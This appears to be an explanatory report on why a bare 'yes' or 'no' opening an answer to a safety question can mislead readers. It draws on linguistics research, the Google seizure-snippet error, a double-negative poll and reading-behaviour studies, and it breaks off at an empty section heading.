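# How AI assistants should open their answers to yes/no safety questions

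## What goes wrong when a safety answer opens with a bare yes or no?

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini whether something is safe, dangerous, allowed or necessary, such as whether two medicines can be taken together or whether leftover rice will keep another day. A bare "yes" or "no" answers these questions directly but can be misread, because "yes" after "Is it safe?" means the opposite of "yes" after "Is it dangerous?", and some people act on the first few words they see. Researchers have seldom tested this whole process with an AI assistant, from the wording of the question to what the person then does, so much of the evidence comes from neighbouring fields such as linguistics, web search and warning design.

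### Honey for a ten-month-old

Suppose a parent asks whether a ten-month-old daughter may have honey. The answer is no, and the facts behind it are well settled. Honey can contain dormant spores of *Clostridium botulinum*, the bacterium that causes botulism. According to UF/IFAS's *Infant Botulism and Honey*, a University of Florida leaflet last reviewed in February 2025, the spores cannot germinate in honey but can colonise an infant's undeveloped gut, where the bacterium can produce a toxin that affects the baby's nerves and muscles. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American Academy of Pediatrics and the National Honey Board advise parents not to give honey before 12 months, and the leaflet extends this to honey mixed into water, food or formula.

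Infant botulism is rare but serious. The California Department of Public Health's *When to Avoid Honey* lists a weak cry, constipation, trouble feeding and loss of head control among the signs, and warns of paralysis and death if the illness is untreated. Many jars of honey contain no spores, but the Infant Botulism Treatment and Prevention Program's *Avoiding Honey* (2025) calls avoiding honey the only known way to prevent the disease. Honey sellers accept the advice too. Several American brands began printing a warning on their jars in 2000, four years after an equivalent label first appeared in Britain, according to the Infant Botulism Treatment and Prevention Program.

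The fact and the right action stay the same, but the correct one-word answer changes with how the parent words the question.

| The parent asks | Correct bare word | What a parent who reads only that word might do |
|---|---|---|
| "Is honey safe for her?" | No | Keep the honey away from her, which is right. A parent who was really wondering "Is there a problem?" might give it. |
| "Is honey dangerous for her?" | Yes | Take "yes" as "yes, she can have it" and give it. |
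| "Honey isn't safe for her, right?" | "Yes" or "No", since English speakers use both to agree | Take "yes" as "yes, it's safe", or "no" as "no, you're mistaken", and give it. |
| "Should I avoid giving her honey?" | Yes | Take "yes" as permission and give it. |

The advice given by a bare "yes" or "no" depends on how the question was worded. "Yes" means go ahead in answer to "Is it safe?" but hold off in answer to "Is it dangerous?" or "Should I avoid it?", and "no" means the opposite in each case. So "no" to "Is honey safe for her?" and "yes" to "Is honey dangerous for her?" both mean she shouldn't have honey.

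A reader who remembers the "yes" or "no" but not the question has only half of what they need to interpret the answer. If people ask "is it safe?" and "is it dangerous?" equally often, whether or not the thing is safe, the word alone carries no information about what to do. Most readers will still act as if it does. Someone who habitually takes "yes" to mean "go ahead" will be right whenever the question asks whether a thing is safe and wrong whenever it asks whether it is dangerous. For the third wording in the table, even knowing both the question and the answer isn't enough, because the negative "isn't" leaves it unclear whether "yes" or "no" means agreement.

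### Some terms

The parent's question is a *safety question*, meaning that someone will use the answer to decide whether to do something that could physically harm them or another person. "Is honey safe for her?" is a safety question, but "Is honey sweeter than sugar?" is not.

The four wordings differ in *polarity*, which is whether a question or an answer is positive or negative. Polarity can come from the grammar, as with "isn't", or from the meaning of the main word, as with "safe" and "dangerous". "Is honey dangerous for her?" is grammatically positive, but "dangerous" has a negative meaning, which someone who looks only for "not" and "n't" will miss.

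The *opening* of a reply is its first sentence. A *bare yes or no* is an opening "yes" or "no" that can't be understood without the question. For example, the opening of "Yes. Honey can carry spores that cause botulism, so wait until she turns one" is just "Yes". The opening "Don't give her honey until she turns one" states the action, so someone who hadn't seen the question would still understand it.

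*Truncated reading* means taking in only the start of a reply, either because the reader stops or because the screen or speaker cuts off the rest. For example, one parent might ask a phone a question aloud while the other, behind a door, hears only the first word of the answer. Or a parent might type "Is honey dangerous for her?" while thinking "Can she have this?", glance at the "yes", and take it as permission. These situations could plausibly lead to mistakes, but how often they occur would need to be measured.

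The result is a *misreadable reply*, one that is correct as a whole but whose opening leads some readers to take the wrong action. The "Yes. Honey can carry spores" answer above is an example. A doctor checking it for errors would find none.

### Three ways for a safety answer to fail

Sometimes the system has its facts wrong. Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* summarises a January 2026 Guardian investigation into AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's AI writes above its search results. In one case Google advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which experts called the exact opposite of the right advice. The advice already stated the action clearly and briefly, and readers could understand it without seeing the question, so a better-worded opening would not have corrected the error.

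In other cases the system has the facts, but its opening word still misleads. The word may be correct but ambiguous, like the "yes" that confirms a danger, or it may be wrong even though the explanation after it is correct. For example, an assistant might answer "Is honey dangerous for her?" with "No" and then correctly explain that honey can cause botulism in babies and that she should wait until she is one. A reader who finishes the reply will notice the contradiction and may well work out which half to trust, but one who stops after the first word may think honey is safe for her.

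The remaining failure occurs when the opening is right but the reader stops before reaching an important condition. Suppose the daughter has already had some honey, and the parent asks whether this is an emergency. "No" is a reasonable start, because the California Department of Public Health does not usually consider one exposure risky. But the department also tells parents to contact the baby's doctor immediately if signs of botulism appear in the next few weeks. A parent who stops reading at "no" is correctly reassured but does not know to watch for a weak cry or constipation, either of which could be mistaken for a minor problem.

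First-aid advice often gives a general answer before the exceptions. CDC's *First Aid for Seizures* says that "seizures don't usually require emergency medical attention" and then lists exceptions, including a seizure that lasts longer than five minutes, a second one soon after the first, a seizure in water, and a person who is pregnant or has never had a seizure before. The first sentence is enough for most seizures, but it gives the wrong answer to someone whose friend has just had a first one, and the correction comes a few lines later.

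A rough way to tell these last two failures apart is to read only the first sentence of the answer. If it could mislead the ordinary asker, the opening needs different wording. If it misleads only the people a later condition covers, the condition is in the wrong place. Some cases don't fit clearly into either group. Gregory reported in the Guardian article *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that Google plays down the warning that its AI medical advice may be wrong. Google has said that AI Overviews will tell people when they should seek expert advice. A general warning that the advice may be wrong is weaker than a condition such as "unless it lasts five minutes", because it gives the reader nothing particular to check. If readers miss the warning, it matters a good deal when the answer is wrong and less when it is right.

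### The seizure answer box of October 2021

The best-documented case of a safety answer losing its "do" or "don't" comes from a search engine. Google often shows a passage from a web page in a box, called a featured snippet, at the top of its results. In October 2021 the Twitter user @soft searched for what to do after a seizure and posted side-by-side pictures of the snippet and the page it came from. *Risks of using “generative AI” for information access* (Bender, 2024), a set of lecture slides by the linguist Emily Bender, reproduces both pictures and identifies the page as University of Utah Health's.

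PhoneArena's *10-year old girl might have died had she followed Alexa's recommendation* gives the wording of Google's box, which began "Hold the person down or try to stop their movements." It went on to recommend putting something in the person's mouth, giving CPR or mouth-to-mouth breathing during the seizure, and offering food or water. Google had taken this advice from a University of Utah Health page that listed all four actions under the words "DO NOT", and had displayed it without those words. The CDC's page includes the negative in the line itself, "Don't hold the person down", so anyone who copies the whole line also copies the warning.

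A careful reader might have noticed that something was wrong. The line about the mouth still included the note that this could injure the teeth or jaw, which is odd in a recommendation. The line about food now read as an instruction to give it "until they are alert again", which makes sense only after a "do not". But these clues came after the first instruction, and someone helping a person through a seizure may already have acted on it.

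The case is solid, although PhoneArena is a second-hand source and both it and Bender rely on the same user's pictures. PhoneArena reports that The Verge, a technology news site, confirmed the result at the time, and that the same search no longer produced it by late December. A Google vice-president discussed the error openly the following year. PhoneArena doesn't mention anyone being harmed by it.

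This was a search extract that Google's software copied from someone else's page, so no assistant composed an answer and no "yes" or "no" was involved. An assistant's full reply usually exists, but the reader, screen or speaker cuts it short. The example is relevant only because the extract left out a very short word that reversed the meaning of everything after it, and the remaining text was fluent enough to look complete.

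In August 2022 Google announced two improvements to featured snippets. The first checks whether the large-type words above a snippet agree with other high-quality pages. The second is designed to detect questions with a false premise, for which no snippet is helpful. Google's example was a search for when Snoopy assassinated Abraham Lincoln, which had returned the correct date of Lincoln's death. Google said it now showed 40% fewer snippets in such cases.

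Neither of the two new systems would have caught the seizure error. Robertson reports in *Google search will stop telling you when Snoopy assassinated Abe Lincoln*, written for The Verge, that Pandu Nayak, the vice-president, acknowledged this to reporters. Nayak said the problem was whether Google's algorithms "appropriately extract enough of the context", and that work on this continued. A check for false assumptions would miss the error because someone who asks what to do after a seizure has assumed nothing false. A check for agreement among good pages could also miss it if it compares phrases without their negatives, because good pages on seizures all mention holding the person down in order to forbid it.

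A few months later, the physicians Alexei Birkun and Adhish Gautam examined Google's extracted answers more systematically in *Dr. Google's Advice on First Aid* (2023). They ran ten searches about bleeding, chest pain, choking, seizures and people who are not breathing. They collected the featured snippets and the short answers under "People Also Ask", a list of related questions, and compared them with international first-aid guidelines. After they removed duplicates and answers to other questions, 27 answers remained. Only three included an instruction to call emergency services, although 22 of the pages Google had taken the answers from gave a number to call.

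That comparison is more telling than the study's overall scores, which were low for the extracts and not especially high for the source pages. The checklists were demanding for a short passage, and even complete articles left out much of what the guidelines recommend. But the extracts usually omitted the instruction to call for help, even though it fits in a few words and most of the source pages included it. Birkun and Gautam suggest that Google's algorithm picks the passage that most resembles the question, whether or not it contains the most important advice.

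They also think a person in an emergency is likely to follow the advice in the box without looking further. Their study did not test this, since it examined the answers and involved no readers. But they point out that Google sometimes reads a snippet aloud when someone searches by voice, and a listener can't see the page below the box.

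## Which questions make "yes" and "no" ambiguous?

When a parent says "Honey isn't safe for her, right?" and the reply is "yes", the reply could mean that honey is unsafe or that it is safe, even if the parent remembers the question. In English, "yes" can express agreement with what someone has just said, or it can assert the positive version of the sentence, the one without "not". "No" can likewise express disagreement or assert the negative version. Loos, Steinbach and Repp explain in *Polar response strategies across modalities* that these two uses give different meanings in replies to negative sentences, which makes "yes" and "no" ambiguous.

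Suppose someone asks "Is it safe?" about a bowl of leftover rice. A "yes" could agree with the sentence "It is safe" or assert the positive version of it. Either way, it means the rice is safe, because the sentence is already positive.

If the person says "It's not safe, right?", a "yes" could agree that the rice isn't safe, or it could assert the positive version, that the rice is safe. The table calls the first the *agreement reading* and the second the *polarity reading*.

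| Reply | Agreement reading | Polarity reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to "Is it safe?" | Safe | Safe |
| "No" to "Is it safe?" | Not safe | Not safe |
| "Yes" to "It's not safe, right?" | Not safe | Safe |
| "No" to "It's not safe, right?" | Safe | Not safe |

*Intonation, yes and no*, by Goodhue and Wagner, reports that English speakers can answer "Is Jane not coming?" with "Yes, she is", "No, she is", "Yes, she isn't" or "No, she isn't". Only the words after the comma make clear whether Jane is coming.

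### Where the "not" goes

A negative question makes "yes" and "no" ambiguous when "not" comes after the subject, as in "Is Jane not coming?" In American English, "Isn't Jane coming?" doesn't have this problem, because "yes" can only mean that she is coming and "no" can only mean that she isn't. So a bare "yes" or "no" is clear in reply to "Isn't it safe?" but not to "Is it not safe?" Holmberg, in *How to answer negative questions*, finds that many English speakers readily say "yes" to confirm a negative when the question contains "not", but not when it begins with a word like "isn't".

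People ask "Isn't it safe?" when they already lean towards thinking it is, and "Is it not safe?" when something has just suggested it isn't, such as a friend grimacing at the rice.

The contraction "n't" doesn't determine whether a bare "yes" is ambiguous. "It isn't safe?" and "It isn't safe, right?" both contain it, but a bare "yes" to either is ambiguous because they are negative statements turned into questions. The distinction between "Is it not safe?" and "Isn't it safe?" isn't completely firm either. People sometimes interpret the first as the second, and someone typing quickly may not choose between them carefully.

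### How people interpret a bare answer

In an experiment by Brasoveanu, Farkas and Roelofsen, 53 people chose between "yes" and "no" to agree with positive and negative sentences. They used only "yes" to agree with positive sentences, but used both words to agree with simple negative ones, preferring "no".

That experiment tested which word people choose, but a person who asks a safety question has to interpret the answer. The linguists Kramer and Rawlins tested interpretation in a 2012 experiment, which *Polarity particle responses as a window onto the interpretation of questions* (Roelofsen and Farkas, 2015) describes in detail. Each participant read a short story, a question and a one-word answer. In one story, Sue notices John's car in the parking lot and asks his boss, "Did John not take his vacation?" The boss, who knows that John didn't go, answers "Yes." Participants rated how natural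 the answer was on a scale from 1 to 7 and marked it as true, false or unsure.

Participants' judgements were as expected after positive questions, but they disagreed much more after negative ones and found "yes" or "no" alone a less natural answer. They took both words more often as confirming the negative than as denying it, so either could mean, for example, that John had stayed at home.

Participants in that experiment knew the facts and judged whether the answer fitted them. Someone who asks whether rice is safe doesn't know the facts, so they can't use them to work out what "yes" meant. The listeners in Goodhue and Wagner's experiment were closer to that position. In one of its eight dialogues, Mark is late for a presentation and sees his colleague Taylor still on the phone. He asks, "Are you not coming to the presentation?" and Taylor says only "yes" or "no". The 25 listeners, mostly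 students, then chose whether Taylor was coming, which the story hadn't revealed.

In 53% of cases, participants took "yes" to mean that Taylor was coming, which is close to an even split. They took "no" to mean that Taylor was coming in 30% of cases. "No" is therefore the better word for confirming a negative, but three interpretations in ten would still be wrong. These percentages combine two ways of saying the words, in proportions set by the experimenters, so they don't measure how often people misunderstand each other in ordinary conversation.

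Intonation made more difference than the choice of word. English speakers sometimes contradict each other with a tune that starts high, drops and then rises at the end, which linguists call the contradiction contour. Listeners who heard it on the bare word decided that Taylor was coming 65% of the time, against 26% when the word fell in pitch. In Goodhue and Wagner's recordings, people answering negative questions used the contour almost only for positive answers, so listeners have good reason to rely on it. But speakers often left it out where it would have been appropriate, and even when it was there, listeners chose the opposite meaning about a third of the time.

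A written reply has no intonation. A voice assistant's reply does have it, but if the assistant said every "yes" and "no" with the same plain falling intonation, about a quarter of interpretations would still be positive, assuming the figures carry over to safety questions.

Someone drafting a reply may not notice the problem by ear, because Goodhue and Wagner found a mismatch between what speakers prefer and what hearers understand. In a further experiment, 33 people answered questions such as "You're not coming to the presentation?" with just "yeah" or "no" and rated how natural the answer was. They disliked using a bare word to mean "I am coming". Those ratings might lead a writer to expect readers to take a bare "yes" as confirming the negative, but listeners in the Taylor experiment did so only about half the time.

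### Rival explanations

Linguists agree that English allows both readings but disagree about where the ambiguity comes from. Manfred Krifka proposed in 2013 that "yes" and "no" work rather like the pronoun "that". If someone says "You didn't win the jackpot", the reply "I expected that" refers to not winning, while "I didn't expect that" more likely refers to winning. Similarly, "It's not safe" contains the sentence "It's safe", and a reply can refer to either one. "Yes" asserts the sentence it refers to, and "no" denies it.

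Roelofsen and Farkas attribute the ambiguity to the words themselves, since "yes" can mark agreement or a positive sentence, and "no" can mark disagreement or a negative sentence. A speaker confirming that the rice isn't safe can say "yes" because they are agreeing, or "no" because their sentence is negative.

Holmberg attributes the ambiguity to the question. If "not" applies only to "safe", "Is it not safe?" means roughly "Is it unsafe?", and "yes" confirms the danger. If "not" applies to the whole sentence, "no" confirms the danger. Kramer and Rawlins treat a bare answer as a full sentence with most of its words left unspoken. Under their account, that sentence must be negative after "no" but can be positive or negative after "yes". This explains why both words can confirm a negative, but they need a separate kind of "no" to explain "No, she *is* coming".

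The listening experiment is a problem for two of these accounts. After a negative question, Krifka's version rules out a positive meaning for a bare "no", which listeners gave it 30% of the time, and Holmberg's rules out a positive meaning for a bare "yes", which listeners gave it 53% of the time. Holmberg's account also implies that each person should find "Yes, I'm not coming" either perfectly good or plainly bad, depending on how they understand the "not", but most of Goodhue and Wagner's participants gave it middling ratings.

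Roelofsen and Farkas's account fits the English ratings of full-sentence answers best, but Goodhue and Wagner think Krifka was right that a reply can respond to different parts of what came before. In their example, someone joins an argument about where John is by saying "I know Mary believes John is home." The answer can be "No, he isn't", "No, she doesn't" or "No, you don't". They suspect the correct theory will combine parts of several accounts.

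For safety questions, the example matters more than the choice of theory because it is ambiguous even without a "not". Someone who writes "My sister thinks this rice is safe" and reads "No" has to decide whether the assistant is denying that the rice is safe or that the sister thinks so. The first is much more likely, since the person wants to know whether the rice is safe, but "No" alone doesn't make that clear.

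### Questions that only turn "yes" around

Many safety questions, like "Is honey dangerous for her?", are clear to anyone who knows the wording, but a "yes" to them means unsafe rather than safe. The table below sorts the main types of question, assuming that the leftover rice is not safe to eat. The experiments above support the rows where "not" comes after the subject or appears in a statement. Most of the other rows follow from the ordinary meaning of the words.

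| Question | Correct bare word | How clear the word is to someone who knows the question |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it safe?" | No | Clear |
| "Isn't it safe?" | No | Clear in American English |
| "It's safe, isn't it?" | No | Clear |
| "Is it not safe?" | Yes or no | Ambiguous |
| "It's not safe, right?" | Yes or no | Ambiguous |
| "Is it dangerous?" | Yes | Clear, but "yes" means don't eat it |
| "Should I avoid it?" | Yes | Clear, but "yes" means don't eat it |
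| "Do I need to throw it out?" | Yes | Clear, but "yes" means don't eat it |
| "Is it OK if I don't throw it out?" | No | Probably clear, but could suggest "No, don't throw it out" |
| "Would you mind if I served it?" | Yes | Ambiguous in practice, since people also say "Yes, go ahead" |
| "Is it safe, or should I throw it out?" | Neither | Neither word fits |

Questions about need have a further weakness, because "no" means only that an action isn't required, not that it should be avoided. That's harmless when someone asks "Do I need to throw it out?" about rice. But if a patient asks "Do I need to stop taking my tablets before the operation?" and the right advice is to keep taking them, a bare "no" is too weak because it leaves open whether stopping would be a mistake.

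It is less clear whether questions about not doing something are ambiguous. In "Is it OK if I don't throw it out?", "no" should mean that keeping the rice isn't OK. But the question also contains the clause "I don't throw it out". If a reply can respond to a clause within the question, as Krifka's account allows, a hurried reader could take "no" as an instruction not to throw the rice away. Goodhue and Wagner argue that the clause people take a reply to address depends on what they are trying to find out. That makes the correct reading more likely here but doesn't guarantee it.

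"Would you mind?" is ambiguous for a different reason. "No" literally gives permission, but people answer the implied request and say "yes" or "sure" to grant it. Few people will ask an assistant whether it minds, but "Would it hurt to take another one?" is ambiguous in much the same way. "No" literally means another one would do no harm, but a reader who treats the question as a request for permission may take it as a refusal.

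"Yes" or "no" may not fully answer two questions joined by "or". In an example from Roelofsen and Farkas, a woman writing a letter to a Russian acquaintance asks, "Does he speak English, or French?" If her voice rises on both languages, she is asking whether he speaks either. "No" answers her completely, but "yes" doesn't tell her which language to write in. If her voice falls on "French", she assumes he speaks one of them and is asking which, so neither "yes" nor "no" is an acceptable reply.

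Two questions that differ in intonation can look identical in writing. Someone who types "Can I take ibuprofen or aspirin with this?" might be asking whether either is allowed or which of the two to choose. A bare "yes" doesn't tell them which one to take or whether they may take both. Wording can matter as well as intonation. Roelofsen and Farkas note that "Is the door open or is it not open?" can be answered "yes", but "Is the door open or is it closed?" can't. "Is it safe or is it dangerous?" can't be answered "yes" either.

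When a question joins two actions with "and", "no" is the ambiguous answer. If someone asks "Can I take this and drive home?", a bare "no" could rule out the medicine, the driving or only the combination.

### Double negatives and the Roper poll

When a question contains two negatives, people can misunderstand the question as well as the answer. The best-known case comes from a 1992 survey of Americans by the Roper polling company for the American Jewish Committee. Roper asked whether it seemed possible or impossible "that the Nazi extermination of Jews never happened". Someone certain that the Holocaust happened had to answer "impossible", which together with "never" makes a double negative.

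In a Holocaust poll, 22% of respondents said it was possible that the Holocaust never happened, and another 12% said they didn't know, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Setting the Record Straight On a Holocaust-Denial Poll*. The apparent doubt in about a third of the population caused an uproar. Burns Roper, the polling company's retired chairman, later disavowed the question. He believed its double negative had led many respondents to give the opposite of the answer they intended, according to *Pollster Disavows Results of Ajcommittee Holocaust Survey* (1994), a report by the Jewish news agency JTA.

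Roper ran the poll again in March 1994 with a reworded question. It asked whether it seemed possible that the extermination never happened, or whether people felt "certain that it happened". The American Historical Association's *Faulty Holocaust Poll Statistics Misleading* prints both wordings. This time only 1.1% said it was possible that it never happened, and 8% were unsure, according to JTA's *New AJCommittee Poll Shows 1.1 Percent Deny Holocaust, Refutes Earlier Survey*.

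The drop from 22% to 1.1% is too large to reflect only a change of opinion over two years, but the double negative may not explain all of it. The new question also gave people a plain statement to endorse. A Gallup poll in January 1994 asked a similar question without the double negative and still found 9% expressing doubt, so other details of the wording evidently mattered too.

The poll asked people to choose between "possible" and "impossible", not "yes" and "no", and nobody's safety depended on the choice. Still, it shows how easily many people can get confused by a short question when nothing prompts them to check. A person who asks an assistant "Is it impossible that this isn't safe?" may not be sure which answer would be reassuring, and a bare "yes" or "no" wouldn't tell them.

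### Languages that answer by agreement

English speakers switch between the two readings, but speakers of many other languages strongly prefer one. In Japanese, someone who confirms that a man doesn't drink coffee says the equivalent of "Yes, he doesn't", and someone who corrects the assumption says "No, he does." Cantonese works the same way. In Swedish, and usually in English, someone confirming the negative says "no".

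Holmberg's *The syntax of yes and no* lists 44 languages that reportedly answer negative questions by agreement and 49 that reportedly don't. The agreement list includes Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Thai, Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. The other list includes Hindi, Bengali, Turkish, Persian, Russian and Spanish. Almost all the sampled languages from east of India use agreement, with Maori and the language of Easter Island as exceptions, and most of the European ones don't. Languages with related vocabularies don't always share a system. Nigerian Pidgin, for example, grew out of English but is on the agreement list.

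These lists simplify a good deal. Many of the languages that answer by agreement also allow answers by polarity, sometimes depending on which answer the asker expects. Afrikaans is on the agreement list, but the linguist who supplied the data warned that a bare "yes" "will almost certainly result in confusion" unless intonation or something else makes the meaning clear.

### French "si" and German "doch"

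Some languages have a third word for contradicting a negative, such as "si" in French, "doch" in German and "jo" in Swedish. If a French speaker says that Claude is not at home, "si" means that she is and "non" confirms that she isn't. "Oui" doesn't fit either meaning, according to Roelofsen and Farkas. In principle, a French speaker can therefore answer "It's not safe?" clearly with one word, whether the thing is safe or not.

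A third word doesn't always remove the ambiguity. In German, "doch" means the rice is safe after all, but if it isn't safe, the answer has to use "ja" or "nein", and German speakers disagree about which is better. In *Puzzling response particles*, Claus, Meijer and colleagues (2017) asked 48 students in Berlin to rate replies in short written dialogues on a seven-point scale. When the reply agreed with a negative statement, such as "The gardener hasn't sown the lawn yet", 31 students gave "ja" the higher typical rating, 11 preferred "nein" and six rated them equally. The differences weren't related to the students' age, gender or home region. When 24 new participants rated the words on their own, 17 preferred "ja" and seven preferred "nein".

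The same experiment suggests that "nein" is riskier than "ja" in German. When a full sentence made the meaning clear, students gave "nein" a median rating of 5 out of 7 for agreeing with a negative and 6 for contradicting it. "Ja" scored 6 or 7 for agreeing, depending on the context, but only 2 for contradicting. So a German reader has good reason to take "ja" as confirming the negative, but could reasonably take "nein" either way. In English, "no" confirms a negative more reliably than "yes", so an assistant that carried its English habit into German would choose the less reliable word.

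These results also conflict with Krifka's account and with Roelofsen and Farkas's, which both implied that speakers would prefer "nein" when agreeing in an ordinary context. Farkas and Roelofsen returned to the question in response, in *Polarity particles revisited* (2019). Repp, Meijer and colleagues (2017) ran equivalent experiments in four languages for *Germanic Responses to negative assertions (English, Dutch, Swedish and German)*. The languages differed considerably, and whether a language had a word like "doch" was a poor predictor of how its speakers used its words for "yes" and "no".

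### Reading "yes" and "no" in a second language

Holmberg says negative questions are a well-known difficulty for East Asian learners of English. Students have told him that their schools warned them about these questions, and some had practised answering them the English way. He expects mistakes to cause serious misunderstanding at times, though he relies on students' accounts rather than a count of errors.

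Websites for English learners often advise them to answer a negative question as they would a positive one. The sites' examples are longer answers such as "Yes, I am" and "No, it doesn't". Holmberg points out that the rule generally works for these but fails for short answers. Learners who know the rule will still meet English speakers who say "yes" to confirm a negative.

A Japanese speaker might ask an assistant in English, "This rice isn't safe, right?" If the assistant answers "No", meaning the rice isn't safe, she may interpret it as she would in Japanese, as "No, you're wrong, it's safe." If the assistant answers "Yes", she will probably understand it correctly, but an English speaker who asks the same question may think the rice is fine. Neither word alone is reliable for both speakers, and the assistant usually can't tell from one typed sentence which of them is asking.

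## How much of a reply do people read?

Someone who reads past a misleading "yes" will usually find out what it meant, so the harm depends on how many people stop early. Studies of chatbots and AI search summaries suggest that most people read beyond the first sentence and pay most attention to the early part, while some barely read at all. None of these studies involved people deciding whether something was safe.

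### Eye and mouse tracking

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded where people looked as they read chatbot replies. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to ask chatbots about subjects taken from Wikipedia. Software estimated where each worker was looking from their webcam and logged it, along with the mouse position, about ten times a second. The final data cover 59 workers and 1,336 questions. Workers saw one reply at a time in about half the tasks and compared two side by side in the rest.

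On average, workers looked more at the early part of a reply than at the rest, but not always at the very first words. In the side-by-side display, they looked most at the opening words of the right-hand reply. In the left-hand reply, they looked most at the end of the first line and the start of the next few, around the top middle of the text. A reader who does this could miss a "Don't" at the very start. But webcam tracking is too imprecise, even with the large type the researchers used, to show reliably whether someone read the first word or the third.

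Workers finished short replies quickly and then reread them, but in longer replies they spent more of their time on the early part and moved on slowly. Readers are therefore more likely to notice a condition such as "unless she has trouble feeding" at the end of three sentences than at the end of three paragraphs.

Some workers read steadily to the end, some read up to a point and then turned back, and some barely read the reply at all. The study can't show how common it is to barely read a reply, because the researchers screened out careless workers. They removed 24 of the original 83 after checking how much of the text each person had viewed and reading the summaries workers wrote afterwards. That made sense for a study of preferences, but it probably removed many of the people who read least.

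The set-up also encouraged reading. Workers had to ask at least three questions on each topic, spend at least 90 seconds asking them and rate every reply. The instructions told them to ask non-factual questions, so few probably asked anything that could be answered "yes" or "no". But they were paid to ask about Wikipedia topics and had no personal stake in the replies, so a parent worried about a baby may read more carefully than they did.

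### Reading as a sign of approval

Chang and colleagues studied whether reading behaviour could help train better chatbots. Developers often train an assistant with a *reward model*, which predicts which replies people prefer. A reward model given only the text picked the preferred reply 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. One that also used gaze and mouse data was right 64% of the time, largely because people tend to spend longer on a reply they like and read further into it.

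The researchers then used these predictions to train eight small language models and used another model, GPT-4.1 mini, to score the results out of ten. Training on the text-only predictions raised the average score by 0.12 points. Predictions that used mouse data but no gaze data raised it by 0.35. Predictions that used both were the most accurate but raised it by only 0.19, perhaps because the webcam data was too noisy.

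Treating reading time as a sign of approval could cause trouble with safety questions. A parent who reads "Don't give her honey until she turns one" may put the phone down at once, because they need nothing more. A reward model that has learned to score replies higher when people read them for longer could give this one a low score, and a higher one to a confusing reply that the parent had to read twice. It wouldn't necessarily favour long replies, since the models trained on mouse data wrote replies about 11% shorter than before. But Chang and colleagues didn't test the reward model on questions with a short, correct answer.

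Mouse data would also be a poor way to find people who stop reading at "yes". In the study, mouse movements followed eye movements closely in medium and long replies, where workers had to scroll, but only weakly in short ones.

### Skipped words and missed facts

In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) used a dedicated eye tracker in a laboratory. Their 24 participants, who all had at least a master's degree, read two replies to each prompt and chose the better one. The replies averaged only 58 words, yet participants never looked directly at about 51% of the words.

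Skilled readers take in many short or predictable words without looking straight at them, so this doesn't mean that people read only half of each reply. The 51% includes both words they took in this way and words they missed, and it doesn't show where in the reply those words were. The data are also weak on the opening because the researchers discarded each participant's first glance, which had often landed on a cross that participants were told to look at before the reply appeared.

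Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that participants looked longer and more often at long words than at short ones. "No" and "not" are among the shortest words in a safety answer, so readers may often skip them. The researchers didn't test whether people who skipped words also missed the meaning.

Replies in everyday use are often much longer than 58 words. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 publicly shared conversations, in which the average reply was 1,115 tokens, or several hundred words. Users took longer to send their next message after longer replies, but the delay levelled off beyond about 4,000 to 6,000 characters. People may be skimming or abandoning the longest replies, though the delay also includes time spent thinking, typing and doing other things, and reply length explained little of the variation in delays.

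Other studies have timed people in experiments. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants typically waited about 30 seconds after a chatbot's message before starting to type. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants spent an average of 81 seconds reviewing a reply before evaluating it. Both times are far longer than it takes to read only the opening, but the participants knew they had to respond.

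*Is That Clear?* also found that people spent less time on a reply if the chatbot had first asked them clarifying questions, even when the reply contained an error. A parent who has just told an assistant their baby's age might assume that the answer takes the age into account, and so check the answer less carefully.

People may not take in everything in a text they read, even one they helped write. In *TraceMind* (Mei, Cai and colleagues, 2026), 62 people used a chatbot to write a public notice, such as an advertisement for a roommate. After about 20 minutes of writing, they submitted the notice and answered multiple-choice questions about what it said. They got 74% right. Each question had four options, so some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. If people guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew about two-thirds of the facts. However, these notices were full of details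 such as times and places, while a safety answer may have only one fact that matters.

### AI search summaries

Many people see AI-written answers in Google's AI Overviews without opening a chatbot. In *An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026), 36 people in a Melbourne laboratory each did ten search tasks using copies of Google's results pages. They looked at each page for an average of 46 seconds, including 27 seconds on the AI Overview.

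That came to 170 milliseconds for each word of the overview, compared with 100 for the first ordinary result. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) estimates that people need about 233 milliseconds a word to read AI-written text. At that rate, the participants spent enough time to read nearly three-quarters of the overview once. This is a rough estimate because the 233 milliseconds is a computer prediction for different texts. Participants also varied widely, and some may have read the first lines several times and the rest not at all.

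Participants in Allawati and colleagues' study spent about four times as long looking at the part of the page visible without scrolling as at everything below it, although that part made up only 44% of the page. The top left drew the most attention. The researchers left out health and medical topics to avoid upsetting anyone, so their results don't show whether people read a safety answer in the same way.

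*The first-ever UX Study of Google's AI Overviews*, a sponsored study by the search marketing newsletter Growth Memo, did include a health question. In spring 2025, 69 Americans recorded their screens and talked through what they were doing while they carried out eight searches. The study classed 86% of participants as skimming quickly. Participants scrolled no more than 30% of the way down half of the overviews it measured, which the newsletter took to mean that most people stop reading after the top third.

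That conclusion is too strong. Scrolling shows which text appeared on screen, but not how much of it people read. The study also measured scrolling only when someone had looked at the overview for at least five seconds, so it left out anyone who glanced at the first few words and moved on. Its figures are also inconsistent, with an overall average scroll depth of 75% but averages of 34% to 54% for the types of search it lists.

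Growth Memo also argues that people read further when more is at stake. The average scroll depth was 52% for a question about artificial sweeteners and health, and 34% for a search for discount codes. But it was 54% for waterproofing boots, so the stakes can't be the whole explanation. In a reply to a reader, Growth Memo added that people comparing the side effects of drugs "really take their time", although none of the eight tasks involved comparing side effects.

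Few people check an AI search summary against a web page. Fortune (2025) reports a Pew Research Center study in which only 8% of Google users who saw an AI summary clicked on an ordinary search result, half the rate among those who saw no summary. Users who saw a summary were also more likely to end their browsing session. Someone who misreads the summary may therefore see nothing else that would correct them.

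### Older studies of web pages

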